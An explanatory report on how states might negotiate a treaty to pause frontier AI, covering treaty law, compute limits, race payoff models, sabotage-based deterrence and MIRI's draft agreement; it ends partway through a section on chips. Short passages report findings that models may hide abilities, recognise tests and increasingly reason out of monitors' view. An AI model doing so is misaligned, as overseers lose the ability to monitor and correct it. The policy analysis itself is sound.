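# Negotiating a global treaty to pause frontier AI: what major powers and smaller states would want

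## What a pause treaty would cover and how states become bound by it

A pause treaty for artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed agreement between states to stop the development of more capable AI on their territory, or to keep it below a set limit. It would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which currently means the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As of December 2026 no such treaty exists, but researchers and campaigners have published rival proposals, including complete draft texts, and the United States and China have held talks on AI.

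Most people who propose a pause want it to last only until somebody knows how to build advanced AI safely. Nobody can say when that will be, which makes a treaty harder to negotiate. Major powers would need a reason to give up large gains for an unknown period because of a danger on which experts disagree. Negotiators would also have to settle what share of the benefits of AI smaller countries could get in return for their consent. And since existing systems would stay in use during a pause, democratic and authoritarian governments would have to agree on what each may do with them.

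### Training, research and deployment

A "pause" can limit training, research or deployment. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. A pause on training forbids new training runs above some size but leaves existing models alone. A pause on research also restricts the search for better algorithms and chips. Limits on deployment apply to the use of models that developers have already trained.

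The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty that would let developers train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they could guarantee safety. An international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs and test models for dangerous capabilities before approving their deployment. For the longer term, PauseAI suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and limiting improvements in computer hardware. The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

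A pause could also be one part of a broader treaty and apply only to the riskiest systems. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a license. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems. States would prohibit developing systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

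Most proposals place their main limit on training compute, the processing power used to produce a model, usually measured in FLOPs (individual arithmetic operations). Training compute is easier to monitor than research or deployment. A large training run needs many specialized chips, housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and the supply chain for those chips runs through few companies. Inspectors can count chips, visit data centers and monitor power use, all of which PauseAI lists as ways to check compliance. Research is much harder to observe, since a better algorithm may begin with a few people and little equipment. Deployment is hard to police because running a model takes far less compute than training it, and once a developer publishes a model's parameters (its "weights"), anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

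A compute limit is also easy to adjust. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) treats it as a ceiling that the parties could raise in steps as conditions improved, until it no longer constrained anyone.

But a compute limit would not fully pause AI progress because, as Finke points out, developers would keep improving their models through better data and algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, whose March 2023 version scored 126 on Epoch's combined index of capabilities. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145. By Epoch's estimate, it took a fifth of GPT-4's compute to train, so it would have fallen below PauseAI's ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. PauseAI would also ban any model that its developers expect to exceed GPT-4's capabilities,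 but checking what developers expect is much harder than inspecting a data center. The group itself warns that a few thousand dollars, or even consumer hardware, may one day be enough to train a dangerous system.

### Why pause before safe AI is feasible

The case for acting early rests on the worry that developers are learning to make AI more capable faster than they are learning to check what it will do. If so, delaying a treaty until there is proof of danger, or a proven method of safety, might mean it comes too late. Four assessments published between August and December 2026 are relevant to this worry.

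In August, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an assessment of the risks from its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is unlikely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that the company raised its rating of that risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low". Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes.

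METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and judged its report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. This was a fairly light review of Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing.

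A second review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used much more private data and covered the automation of AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On December 2, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on monitoring, the practice of using one AI system to watch another and block harmful actions. Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that "alignment is not solved" and find that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*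 (AISI, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

METR and Anthropic agree that none of this establishes that today's models are about to cause a catastrophe. Opponents of a pause can fairly ask why governments should stop an industry whose outside reviewers have just rated the risk as low. Supporters reply that a low rating based on models' limited capabilities stops being valid as those capabilities grow. That is reasonable, but it is an argument about future models, so supporters need a forecast to back it up.

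Many experts reject the forecast. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that fears of AI wiping out humanity are overblown. But Finke notes that leading AI figures from the United States and China have signed a statement that ranks the risk with nuclear war.

Other objections concern the pause itself more than the danger of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, who favor strong controls, expect advanced AI to help cure diseases and relieve poverty, and a long pause would delay some of those benefits. PauseAI concedes that a badly designed pause could backfire. In a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei,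 Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a careful company does most to raise industry standards when it works at the frontier. Amodei has also called for "pacing" frontier development, so his argument is a stronger objection to one company pausing alone than to a joint pause.

### Who leads, and by how much

A joint pause would need to include the United States and China above all. According to Epoch AI, American developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

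Evidence from 2026 suggests a narrower gap, though it mostly compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This overlaps with the comparison between Chinese and US models because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier, and found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3. AISI found that two recent Chinese models performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, that lag had been six to ten months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3 percent. That figure is hard to compare with the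 time lags because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close.

A lag of three to seven months is thus a fair summary, but a negotiator cannot use it to predict what would happen if the leader slowed down, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The US-derived part includes smuggled chips and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies stopped producing stronger models, Chinese companies would have less to distill and might catch up more slowly than the lag in months implies. How much more slowly depends on the size of the US-derived part, which outsiders can only estimate.

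### How a treaty binds a state

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and there is no world legislature that could impose a pause on any country. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the rules on treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. If two countries agreed to pause, a third could therefore lawfully continue developing frontier AI.

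A state usually consents to a treaty in two steps. First, its representative signs the agreed text. Signing does not normally oblige the state to carry out the treaty, but the state must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while it considers ratification. The state then formally accepts the obligations by ratifying the treaty, normally after approval at home. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. Presidents also make international agreements by other routes, which are easier to conclude and often easier for a successor to undo. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties.

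Even then, the treaty may not bind anybody, because it must first enter into force. Negotiators normally specify in the text how many states must ratify, which states must ratify, or both. If they don't, the Vienna Convention's default applies, and the treaty enters into force only when every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. The Vienna Convention itself required 35 ratifications or accessions and did not enter into force until 1980.

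Proposals for a pause differ on which states must join. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group begin and bring in everyone else later. Finke considers a scenario in which the NATO countries and China sign while some less capable states stay out. A small group can start sooner, but it leaves more countries where a developer could lawfully continue the paused work.

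A state can also leave a treaty, and many treaties include a withdrawal clause with a notice period. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. A state can also leave at any time if all the parties agree. It may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, but the conditions are strict. Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would qualify, but thinks one likely case is an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. With a similar case in mind, he recommends only four months' notice for an AI agreement, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. He assumes the less favorable case in which members have no technical means of halting each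 other's AI work, so they would keep to the treaty mainly because breaking it would damage their reputation.

### Where a single state can block the others

A veto is one state's power to block a decision, either because a rule grants it or because the others cannot proceed without that state. In a pause treaty, a state can have a veto over the treaty's entry into force, its governing body's decisions, or the lifting of the pause. It can also have one because it controls something the other states need.

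The rule for a treaty's entry into force determines which states can block it. If the treaty cannot take effect until a named state ratifies it, that state can delay to obtain better terms. Diplomats call such a state a holdout. PauseAI aims for universal signature, and making that a legal condition for entry into force would give all 193 UN members this power, while a rule that named only the United States and China would limit it to those two.

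Once the treaty is in force, somebody has to interpret it, adopt new technical limits and respond to violations. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would give the key political decisions to a council. If the council decided by consensus, any member could block a decision. If it decided by majority vote, a member could be outvoted, and a major power might refuse to join on those terms.

How easily the pause can be lifted depends on what happens by default when the parties disagree. Any one party can prolong the pause if the ceiling on compute stays in place until all of them consent to raise it, whereas any one can end the pause if it lapses without a unanimous vote to renew it.

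A state that controls something the others need has leverage whatever the voting rules. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, so a compute limit would be hard to enforce without the Netherlands. Negotiators could also create such leverage deliberately. Finke describes proposals in which the members would jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any one of them could halt development by withholding its key.

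## When a pause serves the interest of a major power

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so the United States and China would each have to expect a pause to serve them better than a race. Skeptics think neither country ever will. After researchers and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the institute concluded that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

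That is a good argument against pausing alone. Whether it also holds against a joint pause depends largely on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how dangerous the race would have to be for a joint pause to serve a government's interest.

### Two equal powers

Suppose two equally capable powers each choose, once and at the same time, either to race toward superintelligence or to pause. A power that wins the race gets 100 points. The loser gets 20, since it still gains something from the technology. If both pause, each gets 55. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, gives each power −1000, whoever caused it. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *r*, whether one power races or both do. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

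If both powers race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race that ends safely is worth 60 on average to each. If the probability of catastrophe is *r*, a mutual race is worth 60(1 − *r*) − 1000*r*, or 60 − 1060*r*. A mutual pause is worth 55, so both powers would rather pause together than race together once *r* exceeds 5/1060, or about 0.5 percent.

But each might do better still by racing while the other pauses. A power that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it can expect 100 − 1100*r*. This is more than 55 if *r* is below 45/1100, or about 4.1 percent. The power that pauses alone can expect 20 − 1020*r*, which is always less than it would get by racing too.

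| Outcome for one power | Expected value | *r* = 0.2% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Both race | 60 − 1060*r* | 57.9 | 38.8 | −3.6 |
| It races alone | 100 − 1100*r* | 97.8 | 78.0 | 34.0 |
| It pauses alone | 20 − 1020*r* | 18.0 | −0.4 | −41.2 |

When *r* is below 0.5 percent, neither power wants a treaty. Between 0.5 and 4.1 percent, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both paused. Above 4.1 percent, they are in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each wants to pause if the other will, and to race if the other won't.

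In the prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to make cheating worse than complying. At *r* = 2 percent, a power that cheats undetected gets 78, but if the other power detects the cheating and starts racing too, the cheater gets 38.8. An honest pause gives 55, so cheating has a lower expected value if the chance of detection is above about 59 percent. Inspectors would therefore need to catch most violations, though not all, early enough for the other side to respond.

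In the assurance game, a power's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will pause. At *r* = 6 percent, it should pause only if it puts the chance of that above 64 percent. At *r* = 10 percent, the threshold falls to 36 percent because racing is much less attractive.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It starts from two beliefs that advocates of racing usually hold: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If both are true, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be ruinous, and such a system would probably have developed too quickly for methods of control to keep up. Even if the system were controlled, it would give a few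 people enough power to overthrow their own government.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from a mutual race and 0 from holding back alone. A state should then hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Because they think a state gains so little by racing alone, they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that states might hardly need enforcement. But a government that put the risk at 2 percent, with the payoffs in the table, would have a strong incentive to cheat, and a treaty that relied on its self-interest to make it comply would fail.

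*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general rule for how likely catastrophe must be before cheating stops being tempting. The threshold is the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe, both measured against what a state would have if nobody built superintelligence. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. In the model here, the gain is 45 and the loss is 1055, which again gives 4.1 percent. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold.

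Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a compatible result for RAND, a US research organization. They model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the risks they perceive. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. However, one country always builds AGI, and each country chooses only whether to go faster by spending less on safety, so the result is better evidence about an agreement to slow down than about one to stop.

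### A leader and a follower

In practice, American developers are some months ahead. Suppose the leader would win a mutual race 80 percent of the time. A safe race is then worth 84 to the leader on average, and a race with catastrophe risk *r* is worth 84 − 1084*r*. The leader prefers a pause, which is worth 55, only when *r* is above about 2.7 percent. For the follower, a mutual race is worth 36 − 1036*r*, which is below 55 even when *r* is zero, so the follower prefers a pause at any level of risk.

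When a country that is behind in AI supports a pause, it is hard to tell why. A Chinese government that feared superintelligence would favor a pause, but so would one that saw no danger and only wanted time to catch up. American negotiators could learn more from the terms China was willing to accept. A government that wanted time to catch up would resist limits on stockpiling chips or expanding chip factories, whereas one that feared the technology would have more reason to agree to them.

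A leader will want a pause that preserves its lead. If it valued such a pause at 65 instead of 55, it would agree once the risk reached about 1.8 percent. If it expected the follower to catch up and valued the pause at only 45, it would hold out until the risk reached 3.6 percent. The follower can make concessions because at *r* = 2 percent it expects only about 15 from a race, so even a pause that kept it in second place could be much better than no pause. It would still have to believe that the pause was temporary, because an open-ended one could look like permanent inferiority.

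In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader is usually the first to favor a pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, which each state weighs against the value of a safe win. Suppose the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires, and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning. By their formulas, the leader would then join a mutual pause if it thought a catastrophe was at least 4 percent as bad as a safe win is good, while the follower would join only if it thought a catastrophe was at least about three times as bad as a safe win is good.

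The results differ because the two models treat the lead differently. When both states pause in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the leader keeps its 80 percent chance of eventually winning and can now win safely. The follower stays behind and is tempted to use the pause to overtake. In the simpler model, both get the same 55 from a pause, so the leader gives up its advantage. Which state is more reluctant to pause therefore depends heavily on whether the treaty preserves the lead. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the October 2025 call for a ban, but their formulas are public, so anyone can try other assumptions.

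A leader may be harder to deter from cheating than a follower, though it is natural to suspect the follower. At *r* = 3 percent, both powers prefer the pause, and either could expect 67 from racing alone in secret. If its rival found out and resumed racing, the leader would fall back to a race that it would probably win, worth about 51, so deterring it would take a 77 percent chance of detection. The follower would fall back to a race worth about 5, so a 19 percent chance would be enough. If the follower caught up before anyone noticed, it would face an even race instead, and deterring it would take a chance of about 31 percent.

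The size of the leader's lead also affects safety if a pause collapses. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of precaution. When all the teams know one another's capabilities and consider losing as bad as disaster, the winner's level of precaution equals its lead in capability over the second-place team. A leader with a lead of 0.5 runs a 50 percent risk of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 90 percent.

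American negotiators could cite this result when they ask for terms that preserve their lead, since a close race encourages both sides to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk can rise when teams know each other's capabilities. In their model, with two teams, maximum hostility and capabilities that vary between 0 and 1, the risk is 50 percent if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67 percent if everybody does. With five teams and no information, it is 80 percent. Halving the hostility between two uninformed teams removes the risk. Treaty inspectors would therefore do best to confirm that a state was complying without revealing how close it was to a breakthrough. If they revealed too much and the pause then failed, the race that followed could be more dangerous.

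A leader could also pause alone, but only for less time than its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a 2023 debate on the subject, describes a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous. A leader two years ahead could spend almost two years on safety and still finish first. But the blogger notes that the leader may not know how far ahead it is or when the danger begins. A lead of a few months would allow only a few months of safety work, which is one reason for even a confident leader to prefer a treaty.

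The leader's reluctance also depends on how much there is to win. An analysis in the law and national security publication Lawfare argues that the competition between the United States and China has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings little reward, because AI capabilities spread quickly. If the winner gets 70 and the loser 50, the leader prefers a pause once the risk reaches about 1 percent, down from 2.7, and cheating stops being tempting at about 1.4 percent, down from 4.1. Donald Trump took the opposite view in July 2026, saying that whoever wins the AI race is "probably going to win, period". Officials who share his view will demand much stronger evidence of danger before they give up a lead.

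### Threats of sabotage instead of a treaty

Some strategists think the powers could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want many of the capabilities it would forbid. They expect states to rely on the threat of sabotage instead. Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and a state that expected this would hold back. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

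Sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate through open cyberattacks to bombing data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats such a standoff as a possible default. It lists US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program among the precedents.

Such threats would deter a state from racing only if sabotage left it clearly worse off than pausing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. Suppose, in the payoff model, that successful sabotage returned a racing state to the 55 it would have had from a pause. At *r* = 2 percent, racing alone is worth 78 if the sabotage fails and 55 if it succeeds, so the state loses nothing by trying. More destructive attacks would leave it worse off, but they carry a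 greater risk of war.

Other critics doubt that the threats would work in practice. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether a state would see the danger early enough to act, and whether retaliation would be as reliable as it is with nuclear weapons. David Abecassis warns in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI systems might improve themselves within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. He wrote it for MIRI, a research institute whose founder has called for a worldwide halt to frontier AI. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold points out that states cannot observe one another's progress well, and that a sudden advance could surprise them.

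Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these dangers come from racing itself. Poor intelligence about a rival's progress could provoke an attack even if no one had announced a policy of deterrence. They say that in most projections, going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that threats can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because it would have to spend money and effort protecting its data centers and might avoid the riskiest methods.

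But protecting AI projects could make the situation less stable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) generally favor deterrence over racing, though they warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, and they describe deterrence as a route to agreements. Both points weaken the case for sabotage as a substitute for a treaty. A state that wants to sabotage only dangerous projects needs to know what its rival is building, and inspections are a safer way to find out than guesswork and spying. The threat of sabotage is more convincing as a way to enforce a pause that both sides have already defined.

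Researchers at RAND have proposed a less aggressive alternative. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough that a rival's breakthrough would not be decisive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. In the payoff model, resilience raises the loser's payoff. If that payoff were 50 instead of 20, two equal powers would not prefer a mutual pause until the risk reached 1.9 percent, so resilience could reduce interest in a treaty. But a power that still wanted to pause could do so with less confidence in its rival. At a risk of 6 percent, it would need only a 53 percent chance that its rival would also pause, down from 64 percent.

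### Fear, domestic politics and business

The loser's 20 points may be far too many. Some governments would regard a rival's victory as the end of their independence. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss leaders with a "Better dead than Red" attitude, who would risk everyone's survival to avoid defeat. Katzke and Futerman show how an ordinary concern for national survival can have the same effect. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance that building superintelligence would threaten human survival, but a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese military dominance as bad as human extinction, they will build it.

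If losing is valued at −1000, the same as a catastrophe, two equal powers prefer a mutual pause even when *r* is zero, because neither can accept an even chance of defeat. But at *r* = 6 percent, each has to be 96 percent sure that the other will pause, up from 64 percent. Good inspections would become especially valuable, because neither power would want to set off a race that it might lose. At *r* = 2 percent, a detection chance of just over 4 percent would be enough to deter cheating. Powers that fear losing to a rival therefore have reason to want a verified treaty and to reject one without verification.

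Fear of losing control at home could also motivate a major power to support a pause. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also give whoever ran it a decisive advantage at home and make a coup much easier. They are mainly concerned with American democracy, but China's leaders would have a similar problem if a company or a faction of the security services controlled the system. However, leaders who expected to control the system themselves could see the same advantage as a reason to race.

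Job losses could make a pause more popular, since voters would feel them long before any catastrophe. If a government thought this disruption would lower the value of both winning and losing by six points, it would value a mutual race between equal powers at 54 even with no risk of catastrophe, slightly less than a pause. There is some public support for slowing down. According to figures in the LessWrong post, 63 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2 percent said too slowly. They might still reject a long pause if it meant slower growth or delayed medical treatments.

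AI companies have reasons to lobby against a pause. Their investors and employees would collect a large share of the gains from a successful race but bear only a tiny share of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe. Racing can therefore appeal to them even when the risk would be unacceptable to the country as a whole. Companies that have fallen behind may be more open to a pause, since it would also stop their stronger competitors.

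Elections can distort a government's choice too. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidential elections every four years favor policies that pay off quickly over those that serve the country in the long run. Individual leaders may also have personal motives. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that superintelligence could allow people who would otherwise die of old age to live almost indefinitely. The post's author thought that heads of AI companies might take this into account, but that government officials mostly don't.

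### Governments that see little risk, or disagree about it

The case for a pause is weakest when a government puts *r* near zero. At 0.2 percent, two equal powers both do slightly better by racing, and a power with a lead does much better. Better inspections won't change that, because the government doesn't want a pause in the first place.

Surveys of researchers suggest that such confidence is unusual. Roussel and colleagues cite one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. That figure should not be used directly as *r*, because the survey covers AI in general, while *r* should include only the danger that a pause would remove. If a catastrophe is just as likely after the pause as before it, the pause only postpones the danger, which should then be left out of *r*.

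A government that believes engineers will keep AI under control can still have reason to worry about war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid a serious risk of conflict only if its rivals failed to see the importance of superintelligence, didn't know how far the project had got, or believed they could still win. They consider it nearly impossible to keep such a project secret, and if a rival expects to win, the race is dangerously close. If war between nuclear powers counts as a catastrophe, a 1 percent chance of it is enough to take two equal powers past the first threshold.

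Small risks also add up. A 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year amounts to almost 5 percent over ten years, which is more than enough to make cheating unattractive in the model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends race models to include accumulating risks and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Accumulating risks encourage cooperation only if leaders care about what happens after they leave office.

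Governments that agree on the probability of a catastrophe may still disagree about how bad it would be. If they scored it at −10,000 instead of −1,000, cheating would stop being tempting once the risk reached about 0.45 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the US atomic bomb project, would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would destroy the Earth. For two equal powers in the model to be that cautious, they would have to score a catastrophe at about −1.7 million.

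The pause may also be worth less than 55. The blog post *Pause For Thought* puts the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent, but it gives a world that never builds advanced AI a better than even chance of ruin or severe decline within a century, most likely from engineered diseases. It therefore favors short, carefully designed pauses over long ones. If a pause is worth 40, two equal powers don't prefer it until the risk reaches 1.9 percent, and each is still tempted to cheat until the risk reaches 5.5 percent.

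Disagreement between the two governments about the risk can be as damaging as shared complacency. Suppose one of two equal powers puts *r* at 0.1 percent and the other at 5 percent. The first power races, although the second would much prefer a joint pause. Once its rival is racing, the second expects a payoff of 7 from racing too and −31 from pausing alone, so it races despite believing there is a 5 percent chance that the race ends in disaster. Abraham and colleagues therefore think incentives will favor acceleration until states can build cooperation on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger and knows that the other knows it too.

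Roussel and colleagues see perceptions moving in that direction. They point to the warnings that scientists and company leaders signed in 2023, the declaration on AI risks by 28 countries at Britain's Bletchley Park that November, and the government safety institutes that followed. But most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and a government can sign a declaration or fund an institute without believing that the risk is high enough to justify a pause. Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat, is more hopeful. His *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. That is plausible for talks, or for the light framework of minimum safeguards that he supports, but a pause would require much more from the rivals.

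A worried power could also try to pay the other to agree to a pause. In the example above, the unworried power expects about 59 points from a mutual race, so a side payment worth just over 4 points would make it prefer a pause. The worried power would gain 48 points from the pause, far more than the payment. But the unworried power could take the money and cheat. If the payments stopped once cheating was detected, a payment of 4 points would deter cheating only if detection was almost certain. With a payment of 20 points, a detection chance of about 73 percent would be enough.

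## A draft agreement led by the United States and China

Whether cheating on a pause would be worthwhile depends largely on the chance of getting caught. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement meant to make that chance high. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), has fifteen articles, with notes on the purpose of each and the older treaties it borrows from. The November text is still current, since the shorter version that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 both keep the same limits and leadership.

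Members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone build it on their territory. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since it would be hard to prove that a project would lead to superintelligence, any unauthorized development above the draft's limits would count as an attempt to build it. The halt has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think it might have to last for decades.

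They concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign. They outline a gradual route instead, starting with a joint declaration that neither side will be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on the other's power grids, hospitals or banks. Secure lines between officials would follow, then yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments would test verification methods together before accepting any binding limit.

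### Limits below today's models

The limits apply to training compute. The last column below shows how long a run would take on 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that many developers use to train AI.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than 2 years |
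| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | More than 73 days |

Post-training is the training a model gets after its main training run. Under the draft, it includes any new training of models that existed before the agreement.

These limits are far below the frontier. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute in 2023. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about five times. Epoch AI notes that the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". About 30 models exceeded that threshold as of 2025, according to MIRI's summary.

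Companies could keep running the models they already had, but nobody could use a comparable amount of compute to train a successor. The agreement's technical staff could exempt safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and similar work, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objected.

MIRI defends banning the training of models weaker than ones already in daily use, which may seem excessive, on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute it would take to build superintelligence and that developers only learn what a model can do after training it. It compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff, when it is sensible to brake early. Training methods would also improve while governments negotiated. One estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a two-year delay, a training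 run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would today.

That is a good case for setting the limit below the frontier, but not for any particular number, and MIRI calls the choice a gamble that negotiators should revisit. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, since a run that needs 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one that needs 1,000. Negotiators would have to choose between a low limit with a wide margin of safety and a higher one that inspectors could check with more confidence.

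### Gathering and monitoring the chips

The agreement would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a well-funded university laboratory might own that many, but very few individuals would.

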